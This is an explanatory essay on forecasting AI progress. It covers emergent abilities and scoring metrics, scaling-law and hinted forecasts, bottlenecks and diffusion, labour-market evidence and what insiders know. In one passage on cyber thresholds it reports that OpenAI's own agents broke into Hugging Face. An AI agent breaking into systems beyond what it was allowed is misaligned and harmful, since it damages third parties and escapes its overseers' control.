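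One example is Word in Context, a test of understanding how a word is used in a sentence. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without such a change, using about eight times as much computation. Earlier scores had stayed flat because the models were too small, not because of a fundamental limit.

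*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 reply by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argues that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. An exact-match score gives a model credit only if every token is right, so it behaves like the last column of the table above. Counting the wrong tokens gives a much smoother curve, like the column of mistakes.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by the number of tokens that would have to change, and the sudden jumps became steady improvement. It also used more test questions and found that the small models had been better than chance. A model that is right 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions, so a short test can make a weak ability look like none. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92%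 of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules, either exact match or a rule that gives credit on multiple-choice questions only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepted that some abilities improve smoothly under other measures, but denied that this makes the jumps unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, he argued, and giving partial credit for 37 does not help them, even though 37 is closer than −2.591. He agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the score users care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. The smooth measures he and his colleagues had tried showed that small models were improving, but not when their answers would become right.

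A smooth measure can also improve when the ability doesn't. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection to the Brier score, one of the measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question, each equally often correct, a model that always puts 100% on option A gets an average score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. The second model's score is twice as good, though neither model does better than chance at identifying the correct answer.

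A model can become more confident in the right answer to a multiple-choice question and still choose a wrong one. For example, its probability for the right option might rise from 20% to 30% while its probability for a wrong option rises from 15% to 40%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability on wrong options as the reason that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. To forecast the score, a researcher has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

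Some jumps remain when the metric is changed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous metrics at the same time. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases. This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues, who claimed only that some of the reported abilities were mirages.

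For forecasting, whether a jump is "real" matters less than whether anyone could have predicted it. In a GreaterWrong thread about the paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, one participant objected that the researchers had picked measures that showed smooth progress after seeing the jumps. Another replied that partial credit is a natural idea, and expected the same measures to keep showing smooth progress on most benchmarks. Testing that prediction would be fairer, because the measures would be fixed in advance.

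### How accurate the forecasts have become

Researchers have since made considerable progress on the problem Wei described. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a formula that predicted benchmark accuracy with an average error below three percentage points for training runs up to 6.7 times as large as those used to fit it. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that a formula based on a model's losses closely fits its accuracy on 14 popular benchmarks.

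*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned to forecast accuracy from the training records of other models. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. The researchers used a neural network because no simple curve fits every task. Some abilities improve steadily with scale, others level off, and a few get worse.

It is easier to forecast scores with a low average error when the models can already do the tasks. The 2025 forecasts used only runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. If every small model scores zero, there is no trend to extend.

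van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models part of the solution. They might show the first third of a worked answer, or the whole answer with half the words hidden. In a family of models called Delphi, accuracy on school maths problems stayed near zero until the models had used about 10²² computing operations in training. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with about a thousandth of that computation already scored above 7%. The small models had been improving, but the original test was too hard to show it.

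In its simplest form, their formula is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where σ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, C is the logarithm of the computation, H is the amount of help, and the βs are constants estimated from the small models. More help works like more computation, and β₂/β₁ is the exchange rate between them. Once the researchers know it, they set H to zero and calculate how well a larger model will do without help.

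Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the accuracy of a Delphi model trained with a thousand times as many. Their prediction was within three percentage points of the actual accuracy, 25.9%, while a standard forecast from the same models missed by 13 points. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

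This is the kind of evidence Wei had asked for, though it applies to a narrow set of cases. Researchers need a worked solution or a stronger model to provide the hints, so they can't use the method for a problem that nobody has solved. The models in each family also share a training method, and the formula relates accuracy to size rather than to a date, so a forecaster in 2023 could not have used it to predict that reasoning models were coming. The main limit is that someone has to choose the ability and write the test before anyone can make the forecast.

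### The unknown threshold

Even if forecasters could predict every future loss exactly, they wouldn't know which loss is low enough for a model to do something dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares use chess as an example in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. It falls along a smooth line, but nobody can work out in advance how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess.

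A participant in the thread on *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* made the same point about more consequential abilities. He said he didn't know at what perplexity a model could restructure a large program by itself, develop a new pathogen or substantially improve its own training.

Another participant answered that researchers could build a good benchmark for hacking, find a measure on which progress is smooth, and predict how much computation a model needs to reach any given score. He would worry much less about an ability that he knew would arrive at 10²⁸ operations than about one that could arrive at any time. His opponent replied that, in his experience, progress on such benchmarks either was not smooth or did not match progress on the real task. He cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which he thought had almost no precursor.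 But he admitted that hardly anyone had tried very hard to build the right benchmarks.

The argument for benchmarks is stronger now than it was in 2023. METR has built tasks that resemble real programming work, and van Adrichem and colleagues have shown that small models can be used to tell when a score will start to rise. Realistic tasks measure the ability in question far more directly than perplexity does, so a forecaster who uses them has much less to guess.

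She still has to decide which score is high enough, and that depends on the consequences of failure. A system that completes a 50-step attack only 0.5% of the time may still be dangerous. If an attacker can try 1,000 times without being caught, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. Repeated attempts will help less if the system always fails for the same reason. By contrast, a 99% success rate may be far too low for an AI that runs a power station.

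Even real tasks can be a poor guide to the threshold. Kwa writes in the METR note that OpenAI compared the prices of programming jobs in its SWE-Lancer benchmark with AI success rates. Price should be a decent indicator of how many hours an engineer needs, but it didn't correlate with success, and Kwa doesn't know why. A forecaster who expected AI to take over cheap jobs before expensive ones would have been wrong.

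Benchmarks also measure only the abilities that somebody has thought to test. Users can ask a language model for anything, so Ganguli and colleagues warn that whole areas of ability may remain unknown until someone enters the right request. For example, the makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found they could get it to discuss any topic. Developers can use better benchmarks to anticipate known dangers, such as hacking, but not dangers that no tester has imagined.

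### Tasks that AI cannot do at all

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) concludes from this that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks AI can already do to some extent, but a poor way to predict progress on tasks it can't do or does very badly. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from the second group, so he thinks people who extrapolate from present abilities will greatly underestimate the technology.

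His best example is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could do. It doesn't include answering questions, understanding texts, generating images, programming or mathematics. Anyone who had used the table to predict AI's abilities in 2025 would have expected improvements in the abilities it listed and missed these others.

For such tasks, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain, whose resources are known to be enough. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. By around 2023, training the largest AI systems took more than that. He infers that AI developers now mainly lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

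Evolution found such an algorithm with a search that took at most 10⁴⁵ operations. Erdil estimates that AI developers have used up to 10³⁰ so far and will have used about 1,000 times as much by 2030. If the necessary amount is equally likely to lie at any of the 15 orders of magnitude between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, there is a 20% chance that it lies within the three that developers will cover by 2030. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computation.

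The result of this calculation depends mostly on the even spread over 15 orders of magnitude, which Erdil chose because he had no better information. The result is also a chance of human-level AI in general, so an accountant can't use it to predict when AI will learn her job. And Erdil selected examples in which forecasters had underestimated AI. They show that extrapolation can miss entire categories of ability, but not that reasoning from the brain would have predicted those abilities more accurately.

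### Uneven ability

How the brain evolved may explain why AI is good at some things that people find hard and bad at some that they find easy. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, but scientific reasoning is recent. Erdil therefore expects AI to catch up sooner in science than in tasks that depend on the senses and the body. Training adds to the unevenness because, according to METR's note, developers can train AI extensively on any task that a computer can grade. This favours programming and mathematics over work that takes human judgment to assess.

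According to Kwa, time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If the time horizons for software and for computer use by sight both double every four months, computer use by sight is about two years behind.

According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025), the best AI systems in spring 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks but completed just over 40% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. People completed about 73%, in a median time of 112 seconds. Systems that could often do an hour of programming therefore failed at most of the OSWorld tasks, which typically take a person about two minutes.

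Ho cites a rough calculation by his colleague Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs of the early 1990s had time horizons of hours or days. Some researchers at the time saw chess as an important step towards general intelligence, and a chart of chess horizons would have seemed to support them. Ho wonders whether today's focus on software is the same mistake.

Missing information causes some of the unevenness too. Ho went through emails he had received and asked why AI couldn't answer them. A language model can write a plausible reply in seconds, but it has no information about what he said in an earlier conversation or which opportunities interest him. METR's tasks are self-contained, so success on them doesn't show that a system could do a task when that kind of information is missing.

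In a comment on Ho's essay, Kwa wrote that the pace of improvement also varies significantly between fields. If so, a forecaster can't predict progress in every field by adding a fixed delay to the software trend. Suppose software horizons double every four months, while another field's horizons are 64 times shorter and double every eight months. That field would reach today's software level in four years, but by then software horizons would have doubled 12 times, and the gap would have grown from a factor of 64 to 4,096.

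## Why abilities do not settle the social effects

A forecaster who knew exactly what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 would still not know how many people will have lost their jobs to them. That also depends on whether employers find the systems reliable and cheap enough to use, whether the law permits their use, and how much of the work people still have to do. It depends, too, on how competitors and governments respond to the first users.

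### Reliability, cost and the law

Suppose a clerk takes 30 minutes to process an insurance claim, which costs her firm $20. An AI system does the same for $1 but gets 10% of claims wrong, and each uncaught mistake costs the firm $500. Without checking, a claim costs 1 + 0.1 × 500 = $51 on average. If the clerk spends ten minutes checking each claim and redoes the wrong ones, the average is 1 + 6.67 + 0.1 × 20 = $9.67. The firm therefore buys the AI and keeps the clerk, who still spends an average of 13 minutes per claim.

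The pattern of the mistakes matters as well as their number. If the firm knew in advance which tenth of the claims the AI would get wrong, the clerk could process those herself and leave the rest unchecked. The average cost would fall to $2.90 even though the AI was no more accurate. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their co-authors have proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

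Testers can also overestimate how well a system will work. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the tests it relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made.

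Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety, which regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce for medical devices, and they expect AI to keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Doctors also face malpractice claims, and in American Medical Association surveys, about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023.

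The price of computation is often a smaller obstacle. Mollick reports in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that Epoch had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 work alone for 14 hours on a software package that would have taken engineers two to 17 weeks. The run cost $251, or about $3 per hour of human work even if the job would have taken engineers only two weeks. That price doesn't include the time people need to check whether the software is any good.

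### The work that stays slow

The formula that reconciles METR's estimate for Anthropic with its employees' much higher one applies to any job in which AI does a share s of the work k times as fast:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does 60% of the work ten times as fast, the total speed-up is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. If it did that 60% instantly, the speed-up would be 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. Going from ten times as fast to instant would therefore add only about 15% to the output. The economist Luis Garicano told Mounk that a radiologist spends only 30% of his time looking at scans. An AI that read them all instantly would make him at most 1.4 times as productive.

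The formula is misleading when a firm redesigns the work, because s then changes. Mollick describes the Software Factory, which a three-person team at the security company StrongDM announced early in 2026. People write the plans and look at the finished product. AI agents write the code and test it in a simulated customer's environment, and the team's rules forbid people to write or review any code. Each engineer is expected to spend at least $1,000 a day on AI.

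If a team used to spend 60% of its time writing code, 30% reviewing and testing it, and 10% planning, letting the AI review and test the code as well as write it would raise s from 0.6 to 0.9. With k still at ten, the speed-up would rise from 2.2 to 5.3, more than the team could gain from any improvement in the AI's coding speed alone.

AI can also add to the work that people do. If checking its work takes an extra 20% of the original time, the speed-up in the first example falls from 2.2 to 1 / (0.4 + 0.06 + 0.2), or about 1.5.

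The formula also does not predict employment. A firm that works 2.2 times as fast needs 46% of its staff to produce the same output, but it needs all of them if lower prices let it sell 2.2 times as much.

### What happened to software output

Programming is the best place to look for such bottlenecks, because AI is unusually good at it and programmers adopted it early. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when hidden use of AI was less common. The table gives the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

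| Stage of production | Output with AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as a busy period began. To check for this bias, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Any remaining bias could explain the decline down the table only if it affected the early stages far more than the late ones.

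They explain the decline by how poorly code can substitute for the human work that follows it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and infinite if either can fully replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights,

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

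where X is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, and Y is the output. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. With X and H both at 1, Y is 1. Doubling the code raises Y to 1.21, and an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26. A different elasticity might apply once firms reorganise their work, so nobody should treat 0.25 as a constant of nature.

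More app releases did not bring more use. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. New apps became more common overall, with sharp increases on two of the sites and little change on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software made for businesses or built by companies for their own use.

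*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

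Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, but only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with experience. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave increases of 14% and 18%, though the 18% increase was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company placed no limit on employees' use of AI, so the results are probably better than most firms can expect.

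The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, which suggests that the gain did not come from people splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised developers' output of pull requests by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and more than tenfold per pull request.

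Review became the bottleneck, as one would expect from Demirer and colleagues' model. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It responded mostly by using AI for review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also left written comments on far fewer pull requests. Developers did not later undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, He and colleagues could not measure damage that appears more slowly or the value of the added code.

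A survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), suggests that AI review does not remove the extra load. While 79% of respondents used AI to help them understand pull requests, only 13 to 23% let it write review comments on its own.

Earlier data show an even wider gap between use and output. A team led by Simone Daniotti examined over 30 million contributions by 160,000 programmers. Its dataset, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this raised output by 3.6%. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI most, but the gains went to experienced ones. The estimates describe the end of 2024, before agents became common, so they are a poor guide to current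 tools.

### Factories and the productivity J-curve

Industry adopted electricity long before it saw much benefit. The economic historian Paul David, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor summarise, found that the productivity gains were still missing from the statistics nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. A steam-powered factory was arranged around one engine, which drove the machines through shafts and belts. An owner who only replaced the engine with an electric motor kept that arrangement and gained little.

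The large gains came after owners rebuilt their factories around production lines. Workers needed more autonomy and different training, and each industry had to experiment to find out how to organise them. In testimony published by the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) places generative AI in the same class of technologies, whose full effects on productivity appear only after firms reorganise.

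Reorganisation can make productivity fall at first. A firm with 100 workers who each make one unit a year might assign ten of them to redesign its operations for three years. The other 90 would make 90 units a year, but official statistics would still count 100 workers, so measured productivity would drop by 10%. If the redesign then let all 100 workers make 1.3 units each a year, output would rise to 130 and the firm would recover the 30 lost units within a year. Economists call this dip and rise the productivity J-curve.

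The J-curve explains why disappointing statistics need not mean that a technology has failed. But it can also be used to excuse a technology that will never do much, because that would produce the same statistics. Evidence that firms are redesigning their work would help to distinguish the two cases. The company that He and colleagues studied was clearly redesigning its work, though it saw gains from the beginning and no dip.

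### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor built their account of AI on this history. They separate four stages: inventing new methods, developing them into products, a person or firm deciding to use those products, and wider diffusion, which may require new organisations, laws and habits. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does little to speed up the others. For example, much of a company's knowledge exists only in its employees' heads, and an AI can learn it only by working there.

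Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust figures on how many people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. Even if AI had made that work instantaneous, the bottleneck formula would cap the productivity gain at 3.6%. In the 2025 guide to their essay, they conclude that "deployment is not diffusion", noting that almost a year after reasoning models reached ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

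Some of the extra output may also have no social value. Competition in law and science is so intense that AI can start an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many documents, the lawyers look more productive, but neither client is closer to winning.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised part of this account. They had dismissed the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias. They now accept that the feeling has a real basis, because new abilities reach everyone at once and people must keep deciding whether to use them. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

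*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June 2026 essay in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, applies the thesis to programmers. It argues that there is now enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches a certain level of ability. A passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center compares knowledge work to a sandwich whose three layers are deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. It argues that AI compresses the middle layer and predicts that the outer two will resist automation however capable AI becomes.

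The studies of programmers support the "hasn't" in the title better than the "won't". The number of releases has grown much less than the amount of code, as the sandwich implies. But Demirer and colleagues found that agents affect later stages of production than autocomplete did, and He and colleagues saw a company hand most of its review to AI within months. The boundary between AI's work and people's work is therefore moving, and we can't tell from current data where it will stop.

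Hanania points out that AI has repeatedly done things people said it would never do, and he is puzzled that growth and job losses have not followed. Narayanan and Kapoor are not surprised. Bottlenecks and the J-curve are two possible explanations, and a third is that AI's abilities outside tests are weaker than the charts suggest. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) sees no puzzle. He told a historians' conference in November that people are adopting AI in an entirely ordinary, even boring, way.

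Critics answer that electricity is a misleading precedent because software needs no new wires or buildings. In Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI*, a speaker named Misra argues that AI is progressing as far as electricity did between the light bulb and the electric car, in a fraction of the time. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% in less than a year. That is very fast for a change in how people work, though the company had set a target and given everyone the tools.

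Agents might also do some of the work of getting themselves adopted. Firms that installed earlier software had to train their staff and adapt their systems, but an agent can learn a company's procedures from its documents and write the programs that connect it to old databases. Mollick reports that legal and personnel staff at OpenAI have taken up agents almost as fast as programmers, and that a quarter of the company's employees have at least four running at once at some point each week. But OpenAI is not a typical employer, and elsewhere someone still has to give the agent access to confidential records and accept responsibility for its mistakes.

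Slow diffusion could also speed up even if its percentage growth rate stayed the same. According to AEI's *The End of Work*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei speaks of "two exponentials", in which economic adoption grows more slowly than capability. If AI did 1% of a country's work and its share doubled every year, it would do 4% after two years and 64% after six. Someone who saw only the first two years would have little reason to expect the rise from 16% to 64% in the last two, although growth would have to slow before the share reached 100%.

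The critique *AI is not normal technology* accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument, and says they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and employment statistics would not capture that change.

### Jobs so far

The economy as a whole shows little sign of disruption. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson observed that US economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists. But a serious problem for a small group can be hard to see in these figures. If young people in the occupations most exposed to AI held 2% of all jobs and lost 19% of those jobs, unemployment would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points, even if none of the people who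 lost jobs found other work.

Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford found falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI in their study *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but the researchers do not claim widespread displacement.

Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a 2026 study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. But the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and they think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Frank and colleagues found much the same. Garicano mentions the pandemic as another possible explanation.

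The decline began before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have started it, but it may have prolonged it. If interest rates are responsible, the gap should narrow as borrowing becomes cheaper, whereas if AI is responsible, the gap should widen as the tools improve, most of all in the tasks they do best.

Employers' own explanations for layoffs are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. In March 2025, New York added a checkbox about AI to its mandatory notices of mass layoffs. Willison (2026), a programmer who summarised Narayanan and Kapoor's June essay, cites the checkbox to support his view that the data still don't show mass unemployment from AI. But a company may leave the box empty to avoid criticism, or blame AI in public because that sounds better to investors than admitting it hired too many people.

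Even where AI eliminates work, the eventual number of jobs depends on what people do next. About 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to research by David Autor and colleagues that AEI cites. That is reassuring about employment over eight decades, but we can infer little from it about how someone who loses a job in 2027 will fare in 2028.

### Small gains with sudden effects

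A bottleneck can keep social effects small for years, until a minor improvement removes it. In the insurance claims example, the firm needs the clerk only as long as the clerk's checks cost less than the mistakes they prevent. The next table shows the effect of lowering only the AI's error rate.

| AI's error rate | Cost with a check | Cost without a check | Clerk's time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
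| 10% | $9.67 | $51.00 | 13 minutes |
| 3% | $8.27 | $16.00 | 10.9 minutes |
| 1.5% | $7.97 | $8.50 | 10.5 minutes |
| 1.3% | $7.93 | $7.50 | None |

When errors fall from 10% to 1.5%, the clerk's work shrinks by about a fifth. A further drop of 0.2 percentage points eliminates her work, because the firm now saves money by accepting the occasional mistake. Someone who extrapolated her working hours from the first three rows would expect her to keep her job indefinitely.

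Across a whole economy, the change would usually be smoother. Mistakes cost some firms much more than others, so firms would stop checking the AI's work at different error rates. The effects are most abrupt when many firms have similar costs and buy the same AI, since a single new model can then lead them all to stop checking at once.

Cyberattacks, which don't depend on public adoption, can have a threshold of this kind. Suppose a successful attack earns a criminal $10,000 and each attempt costs $50 in computation. At a success rate of 0.4%, an attempt earns $40 on average, less than it costs. At 0.6%, it earns $60, so the criminal can profitably attack 100,000 targets, succeeding against about 600. A test of success rates would show an improvement of only 0.2 percentage points.

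Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses, which lowers attackers' success rate again. They may be slower, though, because every organisation has to install the repairs, and attackers can target any that haven't. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own, so that harm did not depend on any firm reorganising its work. The break-in is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it.

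Mollick thinks thresholds explain much of the turbulence around AI. In his account, AI is not a real threat to cybersecurity "until suddenly it is", and governments then improvised by temporarily stopping access to two of the most powerful models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6. Company plans also became outdated quickly. A plan written before the winter of 2025 assumed that AI could do a couple of hours of work with frequent errors, but a few months later a single request could produce 16 hours' worth or more. He expects such shocks to continue for as long as capability grows exponentially and institutions adapt at human speed.

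### When beliefs about AI have effects of their own

Investors and managers can act before AI crosses a threshold if they expect it to. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if its business survives and nothing if AI destroys it. If investors think the chance of destruction is 5%, they will pay $95. If a persuasive article raises their estimate to 15%, the price falls to $85, even though neither the AI nor the company's customers have changed.

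Several reactions of this kind came within one week in February 2026. On the 22nd, Citrini Research published the fictional scenario that moved share prices, and on the 26th Block announced its layoffs. The next day, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed publicly over who should control the rules for the government's use of Claude.

Mollick presents that week as a preview of the near future, but he warns that none of the three events was quite what it first seemed. Even the dispute with the Pentagon involved complicated issues that were still unclear when he wrote. A forecaster who used the market's reaction and the layoffs to measure what AI could do in February would have measured people's expectations instead.

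The effects of beliefs about AI can outlast the beliefs themselves. Share prices can recover within days if investors change their minds, but a company that has dismissed 40% of its staff can't easily rehire them. A student who avoids programming because of a frightening forecast may be missing from the profession years later, whether or not the forecast was right.

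## What developers know and what they cannot know

Some of the most influential beliefs about AI come from the people who build it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported his departure in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

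The Washington Post replied in an editorial that people who work closely with AI have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become", and that they cannot say how society will adapt. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* (2026), which quotes the editorial, notes that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI lab in 2025. Developers do know more than other people about future machines, but hardly any more about how society will respond.

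### What insiders see first

An insider here is someone who works at a company developing the most capable AI systems and sees its unpublished results. Insiders can already observe some models that outsiders think of as future systems, because companies test new models for weeks or months before releasing them. METR found three such models at Anthropic this autumn.

Insiders also learn about new methods early. Pachocki writes that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw the first results that made it confident about scaling up reasoning models, but the company did not release one until September 2024. For more than a year, a few people knew why progress might soon speed up, while everyone else was extending trend lines fitted to an older kind of model.

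They also know their company's plans, including how many chips it has ordered and which abilities it wants to improve. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics if it focused on that, but the company is prioritizing the automation of AI research. Someone who knew this in advance could better guess which scores would rise fastest. But plans change. OpenAI withheld its latest model over safety concerns this autumn, so an employee who had relied on the release schedule would have been wrong about that model's release.

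| Subject | What insiders can see before others |
|---|---|
| Models already trained | Test results, often months before release |
| Models still in planning | Chips, budget and the predicted average error |
| Unpublished methods | Whether they work in small experiments |
| Customers' behaviour | Usage records, once the product is out |
| Responses of rivals, governments and attackers | Little, apart from signs of misuse in the company's own records |

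Insiders know only their own company's secrets. A researcher at Anthropic may know little more about OpenAI's next model than a well-informed journalist does. Even published figures can quickly go out of date. In early September, OpenAI said its agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). In the company's November report, the figure was 5.7 days.

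Developers see their results early, but those results can still be hard to interpret. Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and says that "we are sometimes surprised by their results". He adds that the results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. He still strongly expects that progress could continue at its present speed until AI is improving itself, and he bases this on internal results that outsiders cannot examine.

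The computer scientist Cal Newport says that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build a superintelligent AI because nobody has any idea how to create one. Newport can judge the methods that companies have published, but not the ones they haven't. In late 2023, an outsider could have said that no known method would produce a sudden jump in reasoning. That would have been true of the published research, but the jump came the next year. That one case doesn't show that Pachocki is correct now. His evidence is the speed of progress so far, and he still has to extrapolate from it.

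### How ChatGPT surprised OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel report in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (The Atlantic, 2023) that employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, so even the most optimistic employee's guess about the company's own product was too low by at least a factor of ten.

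The employees had judged the model's abilities correctly. Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from those of earlier models. Programmers had been able to use similar models for months, but ChatGPT was easier to use, and anyone could try it on a web page. A chart of benchmark scores would have shown nothing remarkable in the week ChatGPT was released, which was probably the most important week in the public history of AI.

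OpenAI now has years of records on how people use its products, which nobody had in 2022. It can probably predict how many people will try the next version of ChatGPT much better than it could for the first version. Those records are less helpful for predicting the use of a new kind of product or the reactions of people who are not customers. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI writes, "We don't know what the future will look like".

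### Why inventors misjudge what they have made

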